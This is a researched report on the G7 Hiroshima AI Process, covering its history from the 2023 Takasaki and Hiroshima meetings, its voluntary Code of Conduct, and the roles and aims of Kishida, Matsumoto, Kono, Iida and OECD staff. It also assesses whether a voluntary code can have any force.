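# The Japanese officials and OECD staff who built the Hiroshima AI Process

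## What is the Hiroshima AI Process, and who held which post in it?

The Hiroshima AI Process is a Group of Seven (G7) initiative on how organisations should develop and use advanced artificial intelligence. G7 leaders started it at their Hiroshima summit in May 2023. It has produced Guiding Principles, a longer Code of Conduct for developers, a group of supporting governments, and a questionnaire in which companies report publicly on how they apply the Code. All of it is voluntary. Japan has led the work from the beginning, and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) in Paris has supplied analysis and staff.

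### The G7, the OECD and ChatGPT

The G7 is a forum of seven wealthy democracies (Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States), and the European Union also takes part in its meetings. It has no founding treaty or permanent staff. One member holds the presidency each calendar year, hosts the meetings and largely sets their agenda. Japan held the presidency in 2023, Italy in 2024, Canada in 2025 and France in 2026. A presidency mostly produces written statements that leaders or ministers agree on, and each government then decides for itself what to do at home.

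A forum like that has trouble continuing a project once the host changes, so the OECD's permanent secretariat was useful. Its staff collect data, write reports and support committees where officials from the 38 member countries work out common standards. OECD members adopted the OECD AI Principles, a recommendation to governments on trustworthy AI, in 2019 and revised them in May 2024. The G7 also drew on the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), which governments launched in 2020 for practical projects and merged with the OECD's AI work in 2024.

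Japan had proposed a discussion of AI governance at a G7 ministers' meeting as early as April 2016, according to Teramura and Iida's *Hiroshima AI Process and Reporting Framework* (2025), a slide deck by two officials of Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (MIC). The new development by 2023 was generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or computer code on request. The American company OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 and a stronger model, GPT-4, in mid-March 2023, about six weeks before Japan was to host the G7's digital ministers. Teramura and Iida put the two releases at the top of their slide on how the process started.

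Prime Minister Fumio Kishida met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on 10 April 2023. Seiji Kihara, then a deputy chief cabinet secretary, sat in on the meeting and explained the government's thinking two months later in his newsletter, せいじ便り (2023). He wrote that the government wanted to hear from developers directly, and that the rules for AI had to be international because AI crosses borders. Japan, as G7 chair, had therefore created the Hiroshima AI Process at the summit. Kihara was a politician describing his own side's initiative to supporters, so his account of the motives deserves some caution. The dates do fit his account, since less than three weeks separated Altman's visit from the first G7 agreement to hold talks on generative AI.

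### From Takasaki to version 2.0

The ministers reached that agreement in Takasaki, a city north-west of Tokyo, on 29 and 30 April 2023. According to the G7's declaration (2023), three Japanese ministers shared the chair: Takeaki Matsumoto of MIC, Taro Kono, the digital minister, and Yasutoshi Nishimura, the minister of economy, trade and industry. AI was one of the meeting's six themes. MIC's *Results of the G7 Digital and Tech Ministers' Meeting in Takasaki, Gunma* (2023) reports that the ministers approved an action plan on interoperability, which aims to make different countries' AI rules compatible enough for one organisation to satisfy several at once. They also agreed to convene talks on generative AI as soon as possible.

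The leaders met in Hiroshima from 19 to 21 May. In their communiqué of 20 May, they told the relevant ministers to set up the Hiroshima AI Process through a working group, with the help of the OECD and GPAI, and to hold discussions on generative AI by the end of the year. They suggested topics including copyright, transparency and foreign disinformation. The passage that created the process did not tell the ministers to write a code of conduct.

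The code became part of the process at a one-hour online ministerial meeting on 7 September. MIC reported in *Results of the G7 Digital and Tech Ministers' Meeting* (2023) that the ministers called an international code for AI developers an urgent task. They also approved an outline of the principles on which to base it. A summary from Japan's Cabinet Office, *Ｇ７広島AIプロセス 閣僚級会合の概要* (2023), lists ten items in that outline. An eleventh, on training data, personal data and intellectual property, was added before the leaders published the text in October.

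G7 representatives met informally on 9 October at the United Nations' Internet Governance Forum in Kyoto and agreed on a draft of the principles for public comment, according to MIC's slide deck *広島ＡＩプロセスについて* (2023). The G7 leaders published the eleven Guiding Principles and the Code of Conduct on 30 October, two days before the United Kingdom opened its AI Safety Summit. In the same G7 statement (2023), they ordered their ministers to finish a "Comprehensive Policy Framework" by the end of the year.

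The ministers did so by videoconference on 1 December. The framework is a package of four things:

- an OECD report on the risks and opportunities of generative AI;
- the Guiding Principles, now in a version for everyone involved with AI as well as the one for developers;
- the Code of Conduct;
- joint projects, for instance on detecting AI-made disinformation.

The version for all AI actors has a twelfth principle, on digital literacy and sharing information about risks. The October text for developers remains unchanged alongside it. On 6 December the G7 leaders endorsed the package as the first successful international framework for dealing with the effects of advanced AI systems. That claim depends on the word "advanced", because the OECD's members had agreed broader AI principles in 2019 and UNESCO's members in 2021.

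Italy took over the G7 presidency in January 2024, and Japan turned to recruiting governments outside the group. Kishida launched the Friends Group, with 49 countries and regions, on 2 May 2024 at the OECD's annual ministerial meeting in Paris. The G7 had also asked for a way to monitor voluntary adoption of the Code, and on 7 February 2025 the OECD opened the Reporting Framework, a questionnaire for organisations that apply it (OECD, *Launch of the Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework*, 2025). Version 2.0 followed on 28 May 2026, with simpler questions for small and medium-sized firms. The OECD (2026) counted more than 50 organisations that had pledged to complete it.

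### What a developer is supposed to do

The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* is an eight-page expansion of the eleven Guiding Principles for developers. It lists eleven numbered actions, whose headings match the Principles, with an explanation under each. Four of the actions give a fair idea of the whole.

Under Action 1, developers should find and reduce risks. They should test a system at several points, above all before release, using both their own staff and independent outsiders. One method is red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. The drafters listed dangers to look for, including help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, offensive hacking, interference with critical infrastructure, models that copy themselves or train other models, harmful bias, and disinformation.

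Under action 3, a developer should publish a transparency report for every significant new release. The report should cover the developer's safety evaluations, the system's limits, and red-teaming results.

Action 6 covers security, including the protection of model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who steals them can run the model without its developer's permission. Under this action, developers should store weights in a secure environment, restrict access to them, and have a programme for detecting threats from their own employees.

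Action 7 is to develop watermarks or similar ways for people to recognise AI-generated content, "where technically feasible". The information attached to the content should identify the service or model that made it, but need not identify the user.

None of this binds anyone. The G7 called the Code "voluntary guidance" in its first paragraph and included no regulator, deadline or penalty. The Code also sets no threshold for which systems count as advanced. It refers only to "the most advanced" foundation models (large general-purpose models on which other products can run) and generative systems, so a company can judge for itself whether it falls within the scope. The word "must" occurs once, in a sentence about the duties of states under human rights law. In several places the Code says that organisations "commit" to something, but a company makes no such commitment until it endorses the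 Code. National or European law may separately impose similar duties on a developer.

An article on the Government of Japan's English-language website described the Code as a list of actions "that AI developers must abide by", although the Code is voluntary. According to the article, the drafters kept the wording somewhat abstract so that parties with different views could agree to it. Yutaka Matsuo, the University of Tokyo professor who chaired the government's AI Strategy Council, considered it an achievement that they included as much detail as they did.

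The G7 also presented the Code as provisional, for organisations to follow "while governments develop more enduring and/or detailed governance and regulatory approaches". The G7 promised to review the text as the technology changed and to propose ways to monitor whether organisations carried out the actions. The second promise led to the Reporting Framework.

### Who held which post

The table covers the people most closely associated with the process in public, with the most recent position for each.

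| Person | Post during the process | Dates | Latest position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fumio Kishida | Prime Minister of Japan | October 2021 – October 2024 | Not in the cabinet of September 2026 |
| Takeaki Matsumoto | MIC minister | November 2022 – September 2023; December 2023 – October 2024 | Not in the cabinet of September 2026 |
| Junji Suzuki | MIC minister | September – December 2023 | Not in the cabinet of September 2026 |
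| Taro Kono | Digital minister | August 2022 – October 2024 | Not in the cabinet of September 2026 |
| Yoichi Iida | MIC official for G7 and G20 relations, later adviser to the minister | Adviser by May 2025 | Adviser and chair of the Friends Group (July 2025) |
| Mathias Cormann | Secretary-General of the OECD | Since June 2021 | In office, second term to 2031 |
| Audrey Plonk | Head of the OECD's Digital Economy Policy Division, then Deputy Director for science, technology and innovation | Division head 2019–2023, Deputy Director since | Deputy Director (July 2026) |
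| Karine Perset | Head of the OECD's AI Unit, then acting head of its AI division | Acting head in 2024 and April 2025 | Deputy head of the division (late 2025) |

Accounts of the process most easily leave out Suzuki. Matsumoto chaired the meeting of 7 September 2023, as the Cabinet Office summary confirms. Six days later, Kishida reshuffled his cabinet and gave MIC to Suzuki, who appeared as minister beside Kishida at the Kyoto forum in October, according to MIC's *Results of the Internet Governance Forum Kyoto 2023* (2023). Suzuki was therefore in charge of the ministry when the leaders published the Code. On 1 December, he chaired the session on the Hiroshima AI Process, and Kono chaired a separate one on Data Free Flow with Trust, Japan's programme for moving data across borders under agreed protections, according to MIC's *Results of the G7 Digital Technology Ministers' Meeting* (2023).

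Suzuki was still minister on 11 December, when he discussed the handover of the presidency with his Italian counterpart, Adolfo Urso (Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, 2023). He left office that week, after three months, and Matsumoto returned to the post. Matsumoto listed himself in an election leaflet as both the 28th and the 30th minister. He was minister for the Takasaki meeting, the September outline and the launch of the Friends Group, but not for the Code or the Comprehensive Policy Framework.

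All four politicians are now out of government. Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi reshuffled her cabinet on 17 September 2026, and none of them is on the full list of members that the Chinese news site 凤凰网 published in *高市早苗新内阁成员名单公布* (2026). Hisayuki Fujii now heads MIC, and Toshiharu Furukawa is digital minister.

There has been more continuity among the officials. GPAI's *Yoichi Iida* profile lists Iida as MIC's deputy director-general for G7 and G20 relations. By July 2025 he was special policy adviser to the minister and chaired both the Friends Group and the OECD's Digital Policy Committee. He chairs the committee as a delegate of Japan, not as a member of the OECD's staff. A different Yoichi Iida, whose career SICW's *Mr Iida Yoichi* describes, became Japan's National Cyber Director on 1 July 2025.

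Cormann leads the OECD, whose member countries have given him a second and final term (OECD, 2025), which began on 1 June 2026. Plonk oversees digital policy, AI, data and security in the science and technology directorate, and ITU's *Audrey Plonk* (2026) still listed her there in July 2026. Perset worked more directly on AI, first as head of the AI Unit and then as acting head of the Division for AI and Emerging Digital Technologies. The OECD's *Karine Perset* profile lists her later title as deputy head. Sara Rendtorff-Smith, previously a technology adviser at Denmark's mission to the United Nations, has led the division since January 2026, according to the OECD's *Sara Rendtorff-Smith* profile.

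## What did Kishida, Matsumoto and Kono want from the process?

Kishida wanted Japan to lead the writing of international AI rules and to win many governments' support for them. Matsumoto and Kono shared that aim, but each spoke mostly about the part most relevant to his ministry. The evidence comes from speeches, press conferences and interviews, mainly between April 2023 and May 2024. Officials usually draft a prime minister's formal speeches, so Kishida's are better evidence of his government's aims than of his private convictions.

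### Kishida in Kyoto

On 9 October 2023 Kishida gave a keynote speech on AI at the Internet Governance Forum, an annual United Nations meeting where governments, companies, researchers and campaigners discuss internet policy. The other speakers included the journalist and Nobel laureate Maria Ressa and senior executives of Meta and Google, according to the forum's *IGF 2023 High Level Session V on Artificial Intelligence* (2023).

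Kishida compared generative AI with the internet, which he credited with "remarkable development in democracy, economy, and society", and said AI was "about to change human history". He expected it to speed up the creation of new drugs and treatments and to make office work more efficient, as the Prime Minister's Office of Japan recorded in *Internet Governance Forum 2023* (2023). He also warned of risks such as sophisticated fake images and disinformation, and suggested addressing them with technology that confirms who originated a piece of information.

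He called for a "balance between promotion and regulation". He promised public support for AI through an economic package due that month, which would help pay for computing services and foundation models and help smaller firms and hospitals adopt AI. The regulation he offered consisted of international principles and a code of conduct, which turned out to be voluntary. Like Kihara, he pointed out that AI crosses borders.

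Kishida also told the forum that the process would include views from outside the G7. He wanted rules that would let the whole international community, "including the Global South", enjoy the benefits of safe AI. The Global South is a loose term for the poorer countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Pacific. The G7 published its principles and Code for developers three weeks after the speech, so participants from those countries had little time to influence them. Kishida had promised the developer texts for the autumn and principles for all AI actors by the end of the year, and the G7 met both deadlines.

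### Kishida in Paris

By 2 May 2024 the texts existed, and Kishida needed to win support for them. He spoke at an event of about 20 minutes during the OECD's annual ministerial meeting, which Japan was chairing. In *Speech by Prime Minister KISHIDA Fumio at the Generative AI Side Event*, Kishida (2024) said governments must "confront the dark side of AI, such as the risk of disinformation". He then announced the Friends Group, which he described as a voluntary framework for countries that support "the spirit" of the Hiroshima AI Process.

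He paired this with two technical projects. Japan would set up a GPAI centre in Tokyo, where experts would run technology demonstrations and other projects. It would also support the everyday use of tools for verifying who made a piece of content, an idea he had raised in Kyoto. One common method is a digital signature, which a publisher attaches to a file so that a reader's software can check who issued it and whether anyone has altered it. A signature helps a newspaper prove that a video is its own, but it does not show that the video is accurate, and a forger can publish without one.

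Kishida gave the meeting's opening keynote the same day. Speaking about the OECD's relations with emerging economies, he said rich countries should accompany them in their development and not impose values on them, according to Jiji Press' *岸田首相、AIルールで国際枠組み OECD演説、東南アジア連携訴え* (2024). The Friends Group's loose terms suited that approach because a government could join without changing any law.

Of the 49 founding members listed by the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan (2024), 36 already belonged to the OECD, and several of the others were European Union countries. The list included India, Laos, Thailand and Argentina, but not China or any African government. Kishida had gone well beyond the G7, but less far into the Global South than his Kyoto speech suggested he would. Membership had grown to 66 by March 2026, according to the ministry.

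Mexico and Singapore spoke for the new members, and Cormann promised the OECD's continued help. Sam Altman of OpenAI joined online, thanked Kishida for his leadership and hoped that the Friends Group would involve the Global South. Two Japanese ministries summarised his other remarks a little differently. In the foreign ministry's version, Altman stressed the important role "played by" the Guiding Principles and the Code. In MIC's *Results of the Meeting of the OECD Council at Ministerial Level* (2024), he predicted that they would play a crucial role. In both versions, the head of one of the companies that the Code most concerned endorsed it in public, though he risked little by doing so because the Code was not binding on OpenAI.

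David Boling, an analyst at the consultancy Eurasia Group, told GZERO Media for its article *Japan confronts the "dark side" of AI* that Japan's approach would be to "nudge countries, not judge countries". He thought the process would struggle to produce more than high-level principles "with limited value".

### Had the process already reduced any risks?

Kishida's strongest claim in Paris was that the process, which had led to the Guiding Principles and the Code, had "contributed to reducing specific risks related to generative AI". The Code was then six months old, and no organisation had reported on how it was applying it. The OECD opened the Reporting Framework nine months later. Kishida did not name any risk that had fallen or any company that had changed its practice.

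Part of the problem is the translation. In the Japanese text of the speech, Kishida said 低減に取り組みました, roughly that he had "worked on reducing" specific risks, whereas the official English describes a result. The same difference appears in his 21 May video message to the AI Seoul Summit, the successor to Britain's AI Safety Summit. In the English version of Kishida (2024), *AI Seoul Summit Leaders' Session, Video Message by KISHIDA Fumio*, he again credited the process with "contributing to the reduction" of risks, while in the Japanese version he said the process had been working on reducing them. The Japanese text from Paris, however, overstates the Code's force. In it, he called the Principles and the Code duties that developers must observe, a phrase that the English omits.

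There is a reasonable case for the stronger English claim, because a company could follow the Code as soon as it was published, without waiting for a questionnaire, and some may have done so. Japan had also carried the results into domestic guidance. Kishida told the Seoul summit that the government's AI Guidelines for Business, released in April 2024, reflected them. Matsuo, of the AI Strategy Council, had told the Government of Japan's magazine that finishing an international framework within seven months mattered a great deal because the technology was moving so fast.

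This shows that the process had produced instructions for reducing risk, but Kishida's own words suggest that people had yet to put them into practice. He said in Paris that the Friends Group "will work to implement" the Code. In the Seoul Declaration nineteen days later, he and ten other leaders were still promising to support putting it into operation. The English wording of the claim that risk had been reduced was therefore premature, though the Japanese wording was fair.

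In Seoul, Kishida also cited the AI Safety Institute, which Japan had founded in February 2024 to work on testing AI systems, as an achievement. The institute is harder to credit to the Hiroshima AI Process. In December 2023, the digital policy headquarters of Kishida's Liberal Democratic Party had praised the process but warned that the world was already looking beyond rule-making to more concrete work, including the British summit and the new British and American safety institutes.

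### Did Kishida talk about catastrophic risks?

Disinformation was the only AI risk Kishida named in Paris and again in Seoul. In March 2024 he told the Summit for Democracy, hosted by South Korea, that deepfake videos and cloned voices hinder "people's political self-determination", Arab News Japan reported. The G7's Code covers far more risks, including models that help with weapons of mass destruction and models that copy themselves.

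If Kishida discussed such dangers, it was most likely at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in Britain, which he joined online on 2 November 2023. Governments there had signed a declaration on advanced models with the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm", as GovInsider reported in *The UK's AI Safety Summit takes cutting-edge AI as seriously as the climate crisis*. Japan was one of the signatories. The leaders' session that day dealt with safety testing, and the UK Government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists Japan among the participants.

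Kishida seems to have used the session to promote the Hiroshima AI Process. The Japan Times (2023) reported that he referred to the G7 statement of 30 October and announced plans for the Comprehensive Policy Framework. A note by Japan's foreign and communications ministries described his contribution as outreach for the process. The Prime Minister's Office of Japan, in *AI Safety Summit* (2023), recorded his attendance in one sentence, without the text of his remarks, so he may have said something about catastrophic harm that the summaries left out. His aide Kihara mentioned fears about military uses of AI in his June 2023 newsletter, せいじ便り.

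This emphasis continued after Kishida left office. His successor, Shigeru Ishiba, gave information manipulation and unintended transfers of sensitive data as examples of risk in his message to the Friends Group's first face-to-face meeting (Ishiba 2025, *Video Message by Prime Minister ISHIBA*). The similarity between the two prime ministers' examples suggests a settled government line, and perhaps that the same officials drafted both messages. Disinformation is also an easier subject for a broad coalition, since almost any government can agree that it is a problem.

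### Matsumoto and the argument at Takasaki

Matsumoto spoke about chatbots on 7 April 2023, before the Hiroshima AI Process existed and a week after Italy's data protection authority temporarily banned ChatGPT. He said he knew of concerns about the abuse of AI and the collection of personal data. According to The Japan Times, he said Japan "would like to lead the discussion" so that analysis could proceed "under an international framework", but he did not propose a ban or a law.

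Three weeks later he was one of the three Japanese chairs at Takasaki, where the ministers disagreed about how similar their rules should be. The Japanese daily Yomiuri Shimbun, which had obtained drafts of the joint declaration in mid-April, gives the fullest account. Asia News Network's *G7 digital ministers to adopt action plan on AI* (2023), a Yomiuri article, describes a plan for coherent governance with shared evaluation criteria. The drafters also considered a call to assess AI models under common standards, but it was not in the final text.

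According to the newspaper's sources, the Europeans strongly resisted the aim of consistent AI rules. The European Union was preparing its AI Act, a binding law, and apparently feared that Japan and the United States would use a common G7 policy to weaken it. Asia News Network (2023) reported that the EU wanted to call talks on shared AI rules a "long-term goal". At Japan's initiative, the ministers instead settled on the word "interoperability".

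The choice of word mattered because consistent rules would require the EU and Japan to ask roughly the same of a developer. Interoperable rules would let the EU keep its law and Japan go without one, provided that one risk assessment satisfied both. The EU could then fine a company for failing to assess its risks, while Japan merely advised it to do so.

The Yomiuri's sources were anonymous, and the paper presented the European motive as a belief, but the final wording fits its account. The ministers endorsed "risk-based" regulation but accepted that policy instruments "may vary across G7 members", according to a Reuters report in The Jakarta Post, *G7 should adopt 'risk-based' AI regulation, ministers say* (2023). Both sides could therefore claim support. Japan's industry minister, Nishimura, had said beforehand that he wanted "agile or flexible governance, rather than preemptive, catch-all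 regulation". Margrethe Vestager, the European Commission's executive vice-president, took the conclusions as a sign that Europe was "definitely not alone".

Interoperability had been the focus of the G7 working group's discussions on AI, according to slides from the Internet Governance Forum, so Japan probably did not come up with the word during the weekend. Japan's contribution at Takasaki may have been to make a term officials already knew the basis for a compromise.

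Matsumoto's public account afterwards put more emphasis on agreement. He told reporters that the ministers had "a common recognition" that they should encourage companies to develop and use AI while setting "appropriate rules". The Spokesman-Review's *G-7 digital ministers pledge to promote safe, 'responsible AI'* reported the remark and the five principles that the ministers had agreed for new technologies: the rule of law, human rights, due process, democracy and using opportunities for innovation. As chair, Matsumoto had good reason to stress agreement, and his statement was accurate, but the ministers had differed over which rules were appropriate.

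A year later in Paris, Matsumoto chaired the AI half of a ministerial session on emerging challenges, which discussed the revision of the OECD AI Principles. He argued that international interoperability was crucial for people around the world to benefit from AI. He also expected the OECD to contribute its strength in evidence-based analysis, according to Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications.

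His position matched Japan's general approach. Ichikawa (2025), in *Japan's AI Governance Strategy*, describes it as promoting innovation, relying on "soft law" (guidance without legal penalties) and stressing interoperability. Interoperability is attractive for a country with few binding AI rules because it helps Japanese companies sell abroad without requiring Japan to copy another country's law.

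### Kono, data and office work

On the same day as Matsumoto's remarks about chatbots, Kono said he hoped that "the G7 would send out a unified message" on AI. His statement after the Takasaki meeting, in *April 30th Press Conference*, gives a better idea of his own priorities. He devoted most of it to Data Free Flow with Trust and came to generative AI only near the end.

Kono warned that a generative system might draw on data tainted by misinformation and produce fake news that causes chaos in society. He also warned that careless handling of data could breach people's privacy and lead AI to violate human rights. He argued that these risks were making Data Free Flow with Trust "more important than ever", and he wanted a new international body for it, with a permanent secretariat, set up within a year.

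The argument works better for privacy than for fake news. Agreed protections for data crossing a border can limit what a company does with personal information, but they do not help an AI developer determine whether the data is true. Kono was linking a new concern to a programme his agency was already running.

Kono was the most enthusiastic of the three about using AI. In an interview in May 2023, he said that robots were "not a threat to the labour force in Japan" because the population was shrinking. When he asked ChatGPT who he was, it wrongly identified him as the prime minister. "So you need to be careful," he said, according to the South China Morning Post's *He's the guy pushing Japan to embrace AI*. He also worried that the small amount of Japanese text available for training could skew a model's results, and said that the government was discussing new data sets with Microsoft and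 other companies.

In June Kono told the news agency Jiji Press that generative AI would be "a great benefit" in central government, provided that officials handled the data carefully. They could use it to turn a white paper into a summary or a set of slides, for example. AI could also draft ministers' statements to parliament, though Kono expected the drafts to be boring. Staff could then spend their time deciding how much a minister should say beyond the draft. Arab News Japan reported in *Generative AI use by govt staff has "big benefit"* (2023) that he had used ChatGPT for a speech congratulating a former member of parliament.

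Kono was still promoting AI in government in 2026, after leaving office. At a technology summit in Tokyo he discussed using it for administrative efficiency and for "broadlistening" (collecting and summarising the views of large numbers of citizens). He also called for fast-tracked legislation, enforceable within a month, against fraudulent online advertising. This account relies on a weak source, an automated summary of PR Times' *Former Digital Minister Taro Kono Urges One-Month Enactment of Anti-Ad Fraud Legislation* (2026). If it is accurate, Kono had become more willing to use the law against online deception. When asked in 2023 about people who defy regulations to spread AI-made misinformation, he had answered that "we'll need to fight back using technologies".

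### Where their emphasis differed

The three men did not openly contradict one another, and their jobs explain some of their differences. Kishida was a head of government recruiting other governments, so he talked about humanity, the Global South and the number of countries involved. Matsumoto had to find wording that the other ministers would accept. Kono ran the agency responsible for digitising the Japanese state, and he was the only one of the three to discuss at length how officials might use a chatbot.

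They also differed in how frankly they described the divisions within the G7. Kono told Jiji that Europe wanted to restrict the use of training data because of human rights and privacy, while Japan, the United States and Britain gave priority to developing AI and would restrict such data only when necessary. He said this within three months of calling for a unified message, and he described the dispute much more plainly than Matsumoto did with "common recognition". Kishida's "balance between promotion and regulation" left room for both camps, which was useful because he needed all of the G7 to sign the same text.

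## Which civil servants ran the negotiations, and who carries the work on?

Yoichi Iida of MIC chaired the G7 working group that negotiated the Guiding Principles and the Code of Conduct in 2023. He later chaired the Friends Group, and he chaired the OECD committee responsible for digital policy throughout. Iida gave the talks continuity while MIC changed ministers twice in 2023.

### How Iida came to chair the talks

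Iida graduated from Tokyo University in 1988 and joined the Ministry of Posts and Telecommunications, which later became part of MIC. From 1991 to 1993, the ministry seconded him to the OECD's secretariat, where he worked in the division for information, computers and communications. After a posting at the Japanese embassy in Germany, he returned to Tokyo in 2001 and focused on international telecommunications and digital policy, according to his Asia Tech x Singapore profile. Before the Hiroshima process, he chaired the G7's talks on information technology in 2016, when Japan previously held the group's presidency, and the G20's Digital Economy Task Force in 2019.

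The profile credits Iida with "leading the discussion to G7 agreement" on the Guiding Principles and the Code, which is good evidence that he ran the negotiations. It is weak evidence that he wrote the texts, because conference profiles tend to flatter their subjects and this one does not attribute any particular passage to him. The chair of such a group can usually decide which draft the delegates discuss and which disputes they tackle first, but every G7 member has to accept the final text.

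The working group met online and discussed which risks, challenges and opportunities of generative AI deserved priority, according to Digital Watch's *Multi-stakeholder Discussion on issues about Generative AI* (2023). The document is a machine-generated summary of a session that Iida moderated in Kyoto on 8 October 2023, the day before G7 representatives agreed there on a draft of the principles. One of his panellists, Daisuke Hayashi of the World Bank, acknowledged that it was hard for the G7 countries to reach a consensus on AI.

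### From Takamatsu to the G20

Japan bases its claim to have started the international discussion on the April 2016 meeting of G7 technology ministers in Takamatsu, where it proposed that they discuss guidelines for AI research and development. Nishigata's *Greetings from Hosting Government* includes photographs of the meeting but does not name the person who made the proposal. Sanae Takaichi, now Japan's prime minister, was the MIC minister at the time.

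According to Iida's slides from November 2025, G7 ministers meeting in Turin in 2017 then agreed on the idea of "human-centred AI", and in 2018 the leaders adopted a common vision for AI at their summit in Charlevoix, Canada. Meanwhile, MIC drafted guidelines for developing AI in July 2017 and principles for using it in August 2018. The Cabinet Office completed its social principles in March 2019. Iida presents these Japanese texts as contributions to the OECD, whose expert group on AI dates from 2018.

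OECD members adopted the OECD AI Principles in May 2019. The next month, G20 ministers meeting in Tsukuba agreed on the G20 AI Principles, which they drew from the OECD's text. Iida had led the preparatory discussions. Through this agreement, the OECD's wording gained support from China, India and Russia, which are in the G20 but had no vote on the original.

Iida later said that the 2016 Takamatsu proposal "led to" the OECD AI Principles and that the G7's discussions led to the launch of GPAI, according to the captions in IGF's *Open Forum #30 High-level review of AI governance including the discussion* (2025). The dates support a more modest claim, that Japan raised the subject early and supplied drafts. Dozens of governments negotiated the OECD text, and the Takamatsu proposal covered only guidelines for research and development.

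### Officials with two roles

By April 2024 Iida was chairing both the OECD's digital committee, which he had led since November 2019, and GPAI's executive committee. The OECD and GPAI were both helping the G7 with the process. The Washington think tank CSIS listed both posts in *In Conversation with Yoichi Iida* (2024), its announcement of an event that the Japanese government helped to fund.

Nobuhisa Nishigata, an MIC official, also worked at the OECD, as an economist and policy analyst from 2017 to 2021. There he helped develop the OECD AI Principles and create the OECD.AI Policy Observatory, a website on national AI policies that opened in February 2020. After returning to MIC, he became director of the Computer Communications Division and vice-chair of the OECD's Working Party on AI Governance. His responsibilities at the ministry centred on the internet and telecommunications, and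 his own biography lists no role in negotiating the Code.

These overlaps probably saved time under the G7's tight deadline, because MIC had people who already knew the OECD's staff, committees and vocabulary. At Takasaki, the ministers praised the OECD's work on comparing frameworks for trustworthy AI and planned a workshop on practical tools such as risk assessments, audits and possible certification schemes. Nishigata, for instance, had worked on AI policy at the OECD only two years earlier and could explain to colleagues what its staff might contribute.

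The same overlaps could create conflicts of interest. An OECD committee chair should treat all member countries fairly, and most of them are outside the G7. Iida was also promoting a Japanese initiative that needed the OECD's staff time and endorsement. A government that wanted the staff to work on something else might have hesitated to tell the chair. Officials who negotiated a scheme and now lead its supporters also have little incentive to conclude that it has failed.

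Nothing in these accounts suggests that Iida misused his position. He held the posts openly, and most OECD members joined the Friends Group at its launch, which means that many of the governments with the most reason to object chose to support the project. The potential conflict of interest is still a reason to seek outside assessments of the process.

### What Iida thought the rules were for

In June 2025, Iida moderated a discussion at the Internet Governance Forum with officials from India, the European Commission and the OECD, and with representatives of Meta and the consultancy EY. The forum warns that its captions may contain errors, so his exact words are uncertain.

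He said he believed the ultimate objective of governance was to "make use of this technology as much as possible, but also without concern". He had made a similar argument in Kyoto, saying that open discussion of AI's risks would help people use its full potential. On this view, rules and innovation support each other because people are more willing to use a technology they trust.

That is plausible, but people can become less concerned without being any safer. A well-written company report could reassure customers about a system its developer had barely tested. Iida's aim is therefore good only if the rules also remove the reasons for concern.

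Iida also accepted that countries would regulate AI differently because their social, cultural and historical conditions differed, but he said they still needed a common foundation in areas such as transparency, accountability and data protection. This was close to the compromise that the ministers had reached at Takasaki. By 2025 he was also praising how Europe was filling in the details of its AI Act. He said the code of practice that the European Commission was drafting under the law reflected many of the comments from Japanese companies.

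Iida was more guarded about the United Nations, whose members had adopted the Global Digital Compact in September 2024. The compact provides for an international scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on AI governance. Iida said the UN's role would be very important, but "we need to avoid duplication". Juha Heikkilä of the European Commission had just made the same point, and Melinda Claybaugh of Meta had complained that frameworks and principles were proliferating.

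Avoiding duplication has a practical benefit, because many governments cannot afford to send experts to every forum. But it also favours whoever started first, and Japan was among the first. Poorer countries have a seat at the UN that they lack at the G7. At Iida's Kyoto session, Luciano Mazza de Andrade of Brazil's foreign ministry praised Japan's leadership but called for an inclusive dialogue at the UN, according to Digital Watch. In 2025 Abhishek Singh of India's technology ministry wanted help with affordable computing power, more representative data and training, none of which a code of conduct for developers provides.

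Twenty organisations had by then published reports under the Reporting Framework, and Iida said they were a little "difficult to read and understand". By November he was passing on complaints from the companies, including that the questionnaire was vague about the intended readers.

### Can a voluntary code have any force?

A developer can ignore the Code without breaking any law, and the Code does not make national laws more alike. Habuka and Socol de la Osa (2024) acknowledged both problems in CSIS's *Shaping Global AI Governance*, although they supported the process and wanted to strengthen it. They wrote that voluntary guidelines do not guarantee that companies will comply. They also called the G7's rules a "patchwork" that forces international businesses to deal with different rights and duties in each market.

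Habuka and Socol de la Osa also objected that the Code "lacks specificity to serve as useful material guidance". The G7 could, for example, define advanced systems by the amount of computing used in training, the size of the data set, or the kinds of input and output a system handles. They proposed common definitions, a list of typical risks, and standard formats for reporting on systems and incidents. They also suggested certification and repeated audits for high-risk systems, which would move the Code much closer to regulation.

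Their reply to the charge that the Code lacks force is that voluntary rules can acquire consequences in other ways:

- Companies may follow the Code as good practice, or because they expect a law later.
- A customer can write it into a contract. A hospital buying an AI system could require its supplier to follow the Code, and could then sue if the supplier did not.
- A court deciding whether a developer was negligent may use the Code as evidence of what a careful developer would have done.
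- Governments can refer to the Code in new laws or copy its content. If several do so, their rules become more compatible.

All of these are possible, but Habuka and Socol de la Osa described potential effects and did not report a contract or judgment that had relied on the Code. Under the first three, rules would also still differ between countries, because contract and liability law do. The fourth addresses both objections, but it depends on governments passing the laws. In January 2025, Canada's AI bill lapsed when its parliament was prorogued, and President Donald Trump revoked the American executive order on AI. Habuka and Socol de la Osa had identified both as openings for the Code.

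The process has had more influence in Japan, through the AI Guidelines for Business, but those are voluntary too. On balance, the reply shows that a voluntary code can be a useful first step, but not that companies will follow this one when doing so is expensive.

### The two Tokyo meetings

The Friends Group held its first face-to-face meeting at the Hotel New Otani in Tokyo on 27 and 28 February 2025. Iida, then special negotiator, chaired it, and about 40 countries and regions sent representatives, according to MIC's March 2025 slides. The ministry wanted to work with more countries outside the G7, teach officials from developing countries about AI policy, and persuade developers to use the Reporting Framework.

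On the first day, the participants visited the electronics company NEC and a national research institute. On the second, they presented their own AI policies, and the organisers launched the Partners' Community. MIC's *Results of the Friends Group Meeting* lists its 16 original members, which included Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and SaferAI, a French non-profit that works on AI risk management. Members take on no financial or other obligations, so joining is a sign of goodwill and not evidence that a company follows the Code.

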